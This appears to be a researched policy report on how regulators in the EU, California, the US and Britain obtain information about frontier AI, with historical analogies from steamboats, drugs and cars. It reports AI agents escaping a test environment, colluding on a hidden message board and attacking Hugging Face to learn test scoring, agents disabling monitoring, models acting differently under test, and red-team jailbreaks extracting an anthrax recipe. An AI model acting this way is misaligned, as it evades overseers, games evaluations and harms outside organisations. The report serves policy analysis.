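The EU asks for information earlier, requiring a developer to notify the European Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta has not, and X signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

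These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes its powers as a sequence:

1. The AI Office can demand documents, such as technical descriptions of a model and summaries of its training data.
2. If the documents are insufficient, or an independent scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model, including source code.
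3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market.

The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of pursuing the case further.

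The European Commission says its AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers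 and for companies that build products on others' models.

Public accounts of these first months describe requests for information, but no compulsory evaluations or fines. It is too early to call this weakness. Christoph compares it with the first year of the EU's Digital Services Act, when the Commission opened cases against several large platforms but fined none of them. He thinks the platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw that the Commission would use its powers.

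### Early access for the US government

The federal arrangement focuses more on access to models than on paperwork. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that the government has not relied only on voluntary cooperation. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

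A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to give the government access voluntarily, so the government can probably get it without a statute. But developers have no clear standard to meet, and outsiders cannot judge the testing. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

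| | California | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers supply | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | Notice of advanced models, documentation, incident reports | Access to top models |
| When | At release, quarterly and yearly; usually 15 days after an incident | During development, at release and on request; incidents without undue delay | Up to 30 days before release |
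| Who receives it | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office | The federal government |
| Who checks it | No independent body | The AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them | The government, by undisclosed methods |
| What officials can do next | Sue for penalties | Demand access, order changes or withdrawal, impose fines | Use other powers, such as export controls |

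### How the facts of the Hugging Face break-in came out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a research environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on these models escaped and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the preceding weeks. A duty to report incidents within 15 days, or even 72 hours, does little good while the developer does not know about the incident.

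OpenAI announced the break-in publicly on 21 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that the company also informed the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the AI Office after publishing its post, or if the AI Office did not tell Parliament. Either way, the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for staying silent, because its power to impose fines began on 2 August.

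California decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This was probably because nobody died or was injured. The state had passed the law partly to learn about losses of control, but the law did not require a report of the best-known example so far. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The next month Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

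The most detailed public account came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how a cybersecurity test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had concluded that they wanted the answers. The difference matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would not have removed a wish to learn how the test was scored.

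Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems, but OpenAI held the records of their messages to one another and their reasoning. SB 53 gives outside investigators no right to such records, so METR presumably depended on OpenAI's cooperation, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead used a subpoena, which he served on OpenAI on September 30th after announcing an investigation that month. OpenAI acknowledged to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The severity of the others is not publicly known. The complaint says OpenAI otherwise answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

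Bonta sued on 16 November under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and he wants a court to order changes and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, which included publishing technical and independent reports.

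The suit also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court might instead count each misled customer separately. The orders to change its practices and the loss of profits could matter much more. The case also suggests that published safety promises can be useful even if nobody checks them in advance, because a prosecutor can later compare them with what the company did.

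Officials who were not close to the investigation understood the events less exactly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers and said that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, whereas California's complaint describes a test in a research environment. This difference matters legally because many duties begin only when a company releases a model.

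According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office asked both companies for information after agents had hacked outside organisations. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies. They seem to disagree because the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. Herbosch concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

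The Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later discovery, the "RubyGems" incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own failure qualifies.

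Bonta's investigation suggests a partial remedy. A reporting rule with a threshold covers only the incidents that the developer considers serious enough, whereas the figure of 80 came from an open question about every loss of control. A regulator could ask for a count of all incidents, with detailed reports only for the serious ones. The count would take little work to supply and would show whether the serious cases were exceptional.

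### Systems that regulators do not know about

Officials can demand documents only if they have some reason to think the documents exist. This is a particular problem with internal deployment, where an AI system is used only inside the company that built it. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system produces none of these signals, so regulators cannot reliably determine which systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. They call this circular, because regulators need information to oversee these systems but could compel companies to provide it only through oversight.

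Internal systems can also be riskier than the public versions. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. They may let these systems read private code, edit experimental software or start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot could do. A company can change an internal system continuously, so there may be no new version to prompt a fresh assessment.

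California and EU rules both cover internal use to some extent. California officials at least learn from quarterly summaries that a company is using powerful models internally, and the EU act can apply to a system that a company puts into service for its own use. But under the EU's code of practice, developers' most detailed reports are due when they put a model on the market, and developers decide for themselves whether a later change is large enough to require a new assessment. New York's register lists developers but not their internal systems. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

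Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing. The EU has taken a step toward this kind of oversight by requiring developers to notify the Commission about an advanced model during development. An inspector who knows a model exists can ask where the company is using it and what permissions it has. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the experimental models came to officials' attention because they attacked a company that could complain.

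### Access without the means to use it

A regulator that knows what to ask for may still be unable to use what it gets. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found seven things that the party in control of a system tends to have and its opponent tends to lack:

- the model itself;
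- the data used to build or test it;
- documentation of how it works;
- logs of what it did;
- expertise to interpret all this;
- computing power to run tests;
- infrastructure, meaning the surrounding software and equipment that the tests need.

Laws on access usually concentrate on only some of what a regulator needs to examine an AI system. A regulator could receive a frontier model's weights but lack suitable chips to run it, or run it without knowing which tests would reveal a problem. To reproduce an incident that involved hundreds of agents, the regulator would also need something like the environment in which they worked.

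Documentation is a poor substitute for examining the system. Cen and colleagues describe a program called FST, which calculated how likely a sample was to contain a suspect's DNA. Auditors of its source code found that the program left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The documentation did not mention this omission, and the auditors had the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure. In disputes over a similar program, TrueAllele, courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 cases.

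Some of these litigants faced what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". They had to show why they needed access before a court would grant it, but the evidence for that need was inside the system. The AI Office is better placed because it can demand documents without first proving a breach, but it is in a similar position to the litigants with anything the documents omit.

Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. Someone who cannot inspect a model's internals may learn as much from its logs if they can also send it many queries and have enough computing power. Regulators could therefore avoid some disputes over trade secrets. The argument also suggests that the AI Office's right to source code may be less valuable than it sounds, since a neural network's code explains little of its behaviour. METR's most useful findings about the break-in concerned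 what the agents did and how they reasoned, and a regulator would need records of both.

### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. In principle, officials can learn things they couldn't learn from paperwork, because they can watch the system at work and question the people who built it. The isolated computing environments in which developers test AI agents are also called sandboxes, but they are unrelated.

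Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, using a model the government's chief scientific adviser had borrowed from clinical trials. Ahern (2025) explains how the EU adapted the idea in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. The AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox, originally by 2 August 2026. These sandboxes are mainly intended for developers of high-risk systems, such as software that filters job applicants. The AI Office is responsible for a separate sandbox for general-purpose systems.

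Ahern doubts that companies will find the sandboxes attractive. Participation is voluntary, and a company may worry about showing its secrets to a regulator. Unlike some financial sandboxes, these cannot relax the law during the test, and completing one does not create a presumption that the product complies. A company could follow published technical standards instead. National authorities may also interpret the act differently, which would encourage companies to apply wherever supervision seems easiest.

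Experience with sandboxes in finance offers limited guidance. Ahern finds little empirical research on whether they work. Studies do link them to more investment in financial start-ups, but this is better evidence of investors' confidence than of what regulators learned. Sandboxes also take a lot of officials' time for each company they help.

The greater difficulty for AI is a lack of expertise. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* reports that national authorities have "limited to no technical expertise" in assessing AI, depending on the country. Outside specialists must therefore translate the law into measurable requirements, find suitable tests and set them up by hand. Each use needs its own setup, and demand for assessments in the EU already exceeds what specialists can supply. The researchers offer assessment services themselves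 and draw on their own dealings with companies and authorities rather than a survey, so their account is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

Their example shows why a regulator cannot leave the whole job to specialists. A system that detects objects with 99% accuracy may be good enough for a security camera but unacceptable for spotting pedestrians from a self-driving car. A specialist can measure the accuracy, but someone who understands the use and the law has to decide whether it is sufficient. A sandbox can help officials develop this judgement over time, though it needs a fair amount of expertise to begin with. Another weakness, for frontier models, is that a company can decline to take part.

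### When the evidence itself is unreliable

A skilled regulator with full access to a frontier model could still misjudge it, because these models can often detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. An agency with 30 days to examine a model may have time to run many tests but not to check whether the results hold in ordinary use.

A regulator may also be testing a different configuration from the one that causes harm. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. If so, an accurate evaluation of the public version could still provide little information about the danger from the experimental one. The regulator would have to ask which version it had received and what permissions and safeguards the others had.

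Records of real use help check test results, but they depend on the developer's monitoring. In October 2026, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. A company in this position could honestly send a regulator all its records, and the most important events could still be missing from them.

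A model that recognises a test does not always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how their evaluation was scored, so the test gave them a reason to misbehave. Regulators therefore need to examine whether models hide their behaviour during a test and how they respond to the incentives it creates. They also need some records that the models cannot alter, such as logs on separate systems or evidence from outside organisations that the agents contact.

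## How earlier regulators acquired technical knowledge

Long before AI, regulators often knew less than the companies they oversaw. American officials have tried paying outside researchers, borrowing engineers from another agency, charging an industry for the staff who review its products, and giving the legislature its own advisers. Officials learned a good deal each time. Whether that knowledge made anyone safer depended largely on who had the authority to use it and who kept paying for it.

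### Research on steamboat boilers

Steamboat boilers began to explode in the United States in 1816. Over the next three decades, 185 steamboats blew up on western rivers and 45 elsewhere, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Engineers disagreed about the cause. Some thought that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought that adding water to an overheated boiler sharply raised the pressure.

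In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, decided to investigate steamboat boiler explosions. Samuel Ingham, the Treasury secretary, had sent out his own investigators, but steamboat owners refused to help them. He read about the institute's plans in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. *Administration and “The Democracy”* (Mashaw, 2008) puts the budget at $1,500 and describes the project as the first partnership between the federal government and a scientific institution.

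The researchers built a small glass boiler, fitted with thermometers and a water gauge, and a larger one of iron. They blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry. They found that adding water to a hot boiler lowered the pressure, and that a slow rise in pressure could cause as violent an explosion as a sudden one. A second team measured how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper. The work took almost seven years. The institute's report in 1836 came with a draft law that would have set standards for the metal and required hydrostatic tests at three times the normal operating pressure, in which an inspector pumps water into a boiler to see whether it holds.

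Congress showed little interest until April 1838, when the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. The law it passed that summer left out nearly all of the institute's technical advice. Judges appointed the inspectors, who only had to find a boiler "fit for use". The owner paid them $5 for each boiler they certified, and since boats travelled long distances, a captain could look for the most lenient inspector on the route. One of the law's few technical rules required iron rods or chains in the steering gear, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress repealed the rule in 1843. The law also relied on the threat of prosecution, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine.

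A second law, in 1852, created a board of nine supervising inspectors. Local inspectors now received a salary, and the owners' fees went to the Treasury. These inspectors tested boilers every year at one and a half times the working pressure, licensed pilots and engineers, and could keep a boat out of service. The board wrote rules, collected accident reports and revised the rules as it learned. It also obtained money for experiments, which showed that supposedly fire-retardant paints did not work.

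The inspectors got their technical knowledge from the industry they regulated, because no engineering profession yet existed to supply it. The board's first president was a steamboat captain. Another member had been tried for manslaughter and acquitted after 15 passengers drowned in a steamboat race. The law barred inspectors from cases in which they had a conflict of interest, and the board seems to have kept some independence. When an inventor used influential friends to get the Treasury secretary to request a report on his safety device, the board replied that the device would not work.

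### Deaths before and after the steamboat laws

The board reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the 1852 law and 315 in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier figure were halved, deaths would have fallen by about 60% while traffic grew.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an unpublished draft, compiled better data on boiler explosions and divided them by the distance people travelled. Their yearly rates for the western rivers give these averages per 100 million person-miles:

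| Period | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1833–37, before the first law | 2.3 | 22 |
| 1839–43, after the first law | 1.0 | 8 |
| 1848–52, before the second law | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1853–57, after the second law | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1858–60 | 0.2 | 4 |

Steamboat travel was already getting safer before Congress acted, as builders and crews improved their machinery and methods. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect of the 1838 law but a clear effect of the 1852 law. They projected that without the 1852 law, the explosion rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. The law therefore seems to have sped up an improvement that would partly have happened anyway.

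They suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Only 500 separate copies of the Franklin Institute's study existed, and many steamboat engineers never learned of it. In 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from it. The suggestion is plausible, but their own figures give it little support, because they found no significant change when they tested for one starting in 1850, soon after the report came out. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books doubts Mashaw's claim that the inspectors saved lives, but the timing of the fall is decent evidence for his claim.

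### Whether ignorance caused the delay

Congress was slow to regulate steamboats partly because it lacked technical knowledge. In 1832 a House committee doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how to build them. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, lists several obstacles to regulation, including disagreement about the causes of explosions, opposition from owners and, most seriously, doubts about Congress's constitutional powers. But Mashaw finds little trace of the constitutional doubts in the debates of 1838 and 1852.

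Some good remedies were available before anyone understood why steam boilers exploded. In 1817 a panel in Philadelphia reached no definite conclusion about the cause, but it recommended testing boilers and fitting two safety valves, with one locked to prevent tampering. France had regulated boilers since 1823, and the Franklin Institute's journal published translations of the French rules. By 1836 the institute had disproved the main mistaken theories about the explosions, but Congress took another 16 years to require proper tests and a locked valve. Even then it halved the recommended test pressure without any apparent scientific reason. Ignorance can therefore explain at most the first 20 years of the delay, and politics is a much better explanation for the rest.

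Mashaw concludes that the 1852 law worked mainly because it created permanent inspectors with the power to license boats and make rules. Their control was still patchy. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed well over 1,000 people. Congress centralized inspection further in 1871, and the Coast Guard does this work today.

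### Borrowed engineers and Toyota's accelerators

By early 2010 Toyota was recalling millions of cars in the United States, eventually nearly 8 million, because accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had linked the problem to at least 50 reported deaths, according to *NASA Study Clears Electronics in 2010 Toyota Recall* (2011). Some drivers and members of Congress suspected the electronics were also at fault.

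NHTSA was poorly equipped to determine whether electronic faults were causing Toyotas to accelerate unintentionally. Representative Henry Waxman said in February 2010 that agency officials had told his committee they employed no electrical or software engineers. Congress asked for a study, and NHTSA enlisted NASA engineers who specialised in computer-controlled systems, electromagnetic interference and software, according to Quality Digest's *Results from NHTSA-NASA Study of Toyota Acceleration Problem* (2011). During the ten-month study, the engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation. In February 2011 the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced that there was no electronic cause for high-speed unintended acceleration, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

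NASA's conclusion was more cautious. The Legal Examiner, a law blog, quotes a passage from the full report saying that two faults could in theory combine, under very specific conditions, to cause unintended acceleration. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert who had spent many months with the source code testified that defects in it could have caused the car to accelerate. A jury cannot settle an engineering question, but the case showed that people still disputed this one after the ten-month study.

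Borrowing engineers from NASA, which had no stake in selling cars, gave NHTSA skills it could not have hired quickly, but those engineers had other jobs to return to. The National Academies describe the February 2011 report as NHTSA's most comprehensive on unintended acceleration since a study it sponsored more than 20 years earlier. Between the two, carmakers had replaced mechanical throttle cables with electronics, so the agency had let its knowledge fall behind the cars it regulated.

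The recalls began before the study, because NHTSA could act on the pedals and floor mats without understanding the software. In 2012 it also proposed that cars have a system that lets the brake override the accelerator, which would help whatever the cause of the unintended acceleration.

### Drug reviewers paid by the industry

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had in-house experts for much longer, and its powers grew in stages along with its scientific knowledge. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from sale but not block them before they went on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects abroad, a 1962 law required proof of effectiveness as well. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024)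 attributes these changes to crises combined with advances in pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials.

By the 1980s the FDA had the authority and the expertise but too few reviewers. Drug companies complained about long delays, and so did people with AIDS, who were dying while they waited. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications. The agency had to spend the money on reviews and promised to meet deadlines. In the first eight years it increased the number of reviewers by 77%. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

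The evidence on safety is mixed. Congress's auditors found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.1% of the drugs approved in the eight years before the act and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. So few drugs were withdrawn that the difference could easily be chance. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. If the pattern is real, it suggests that reviewers hurried to meet deadlines.

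The fees also favoured work before approval, because at first the FDA could not spend them on monitoring drugs already on the market. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and strengthened the agency's powers over approved drugs in 2007, after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Even so, Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 which found that within five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

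Some people regard drug companies' fees as regulatory capture, since the fees now fund about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. Owners paid for inspections under both steamboat laws, but under the 1838 law they could also choose the inspector, who lost the fee if they went elsewhere. A drug company cannot choose its reviewer, and it pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so a favourable decision is much harder to buy. But the fees expire every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The industry can therefore influence what the agency treats as good performance, and it has good reason to ask for speed.

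The same dependence has helped the system last. Companies cannot sell new drugs without reviewers, so they lobby Congress to renew the fees. Carpenter and Ezell point out that companies depend on the agency as well. A firm with several drugs in development wants to be on good terms with the agency that will review them, so it has a reason to behave well even after its current products are on sale.

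### Advisers for Congress

The Office of Technology Assessment had no such supporters outside government. Congress created it in 1972, after disputes over projects such as a supersonic airliner left many members feeling they depended too much on the executive branch for technical advice. It began work in 1974 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Its staff of fewer than 200 worked with panels of outside experts and industry representatives. By the time it closed, it was spending a little over $20 million a year and had produced about 750 studies.

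The Office of Technology Assessment set out options for Congress without recommending one, which helped it keep the trust of both parties. In 1983 it reported little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. The ban was one of the office's clearer successes, though unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for it. A major study often took more than a year, and critics complained that some arrived after Congress had decided.

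Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and they stopped funding the office the following year. They never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could reopen it by providing money. The House voted for $6 million to reopen it in 2019, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a larger technology team that year and has taken over some of the office's work. In 2026 Moran cited AI in the latest of many calls to rebuild the office.

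The office was cheap to run, and no scandal or serious failure preceded its closure. It was easy to abolish because nobody needed its approval to do anything. If Congress revived it in the same form, it would be vulnerable to the next round of budget cuts, however good its work on AI.

### Applying the FDA's experience to AI

Many people have proposed an FDA for AI, and Carpenter and Ezell examine what this would require. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Under such a system, companies follow the regulator's testing standards because they need its approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers.

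The FDA's approval system works for drugs partly because they meet conditions that AI does not yet meet. A drug is a specific molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern the same product. Developers and customers keep altering AI models after release, and it is unclear how much a model must change before it counts as a new product that needs separate approval. The FDA also knows most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as by damaging the liver, and can use large trials to estimate how likely those harms are, but there are no comparable data on AI catastrophes.

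Even well-informed regulators can fail to test for the right danger. Carpenter and Ezell cite the tests that American financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Those regulators had far more information than AI regulators do. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and banks supplied hundreds of measurements every quarter.

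Enforcement would be difficult too. A drug company cannot easily hide a new medicine, because doctors have to prescribe it and insurers have to pay for it, but a developer could train a model in secret or in another country. Carpenter and Ezell think the cost of training helps, since it limits the number of developers, and that officials might be able to monitor the large data centres that training requires. Their example from medicine also gives some reason to hope that competition between countries won't weaken regulation. European drug rules were once weaker than American ones, but Europe moved towards the stricter standard rather than the United States lowering its own.

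They think that evidence-seeking rules could prepare the way for an AI approval system like the FDA's, which took most of a century to develop. The steamboat inspectors similarly learned from each year's accident reports.

This gradual approach is least suitable for the most severe risks. Congress acted on steamboats and drugs after disasters that killed around 100 or 150 people, and it had time to correct its first attempts. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators might not get a second attempt after a severe enough AI accident, so strict rules may be needed from the start.

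## How governments have built AI expertise since 2023

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could develop effective rules only "if they understand the technology better than they do today". The United States set up a similar institute that year, and the EU's AI Office followed in 2024. The British institute now has money and skilled staff but no power over companies. The AI Office has strong powers but is still hiring people to use them. The American body has a small budget and no permanent head, although the US government has more influence over the leading developers than any other government.

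### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it has outlasted the premierships of Sunak and his successor, Keir Starmer.

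The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year, or about $88 million. The New York Times reports £360 million, presumably a total for several years. The institute also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, so it can run its own large experiments.

The institute probably has well over 100 staff, though counts vary. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but the institute claims more than 100 technical staff, not counting those in policy and operations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of one of the institute's strategists, describes the institute's growth from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years.

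The institute could not match what AI companies pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year. Many of them gave up pay packages worth millions, and some call the job a "tour of duty". The institute offered them access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and an organisation designed to work like a start-up inside government. It also hired well-known people for the top jobs, which probably helped it recruit others. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

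Other staff came from the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont was in charge of AI at GCHQ, the UK's electronic intelligence agency, before becoming interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported in 2025. Recruits from GCHQ know how an attacker might use a model, which complements what recruits from AI companies know about how developers build and test one.

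The institute uses these skills in its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. A reporter watched four of its members ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The team also took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT and obtain hacking advice. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A legislator could not have learned from the developers' safety documents alone how much effort it took to defeat the safeguards.

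Staff can do this only with models that companies let them use. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute access before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. The committee wanted the government to name those developers. Access has since improved. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

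It is less clear how much the institute knows about how developers make their models. The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the top models, but the institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches. Both could be partly true if companies discuss their safety methods with the institute but keep their training data and techniques secret. The institute has no legal right to the information. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

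### What the British institute's tests have changed

The most direct effect has been on developers' safeguards. The institute reports the weaknesses it finds, and Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies try to fix them and then report back. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute's tests had found many vulnerabilities in AI models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

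In September 2025 OpenAI announced that the American centre's testers had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

These evaluations clearly changed what developers did, but the companies had their own reasons to make the repairs. The evidence of influence would be stronger if a company had delayed or cancelled a profitable release on a government body's advice.

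The institute's clearest effect on its own government came in November 2026, when its two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on 30 November, and Burnham quoted from it to a parliamentary committee that day. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham wants the G-20 countries to agree a compact on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). His principles include human control and independent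 verification of how companies develop AI.

Part of the evidence came from the institute's measurements, over several years, of the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute first found this length doubling every eight months, but that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. This change raised the yearly growth rate from nearly threefold to more than fivefold. A single evaluation could not have shown this acceleration, so the finding depended on a permanent team that tested one model after another.

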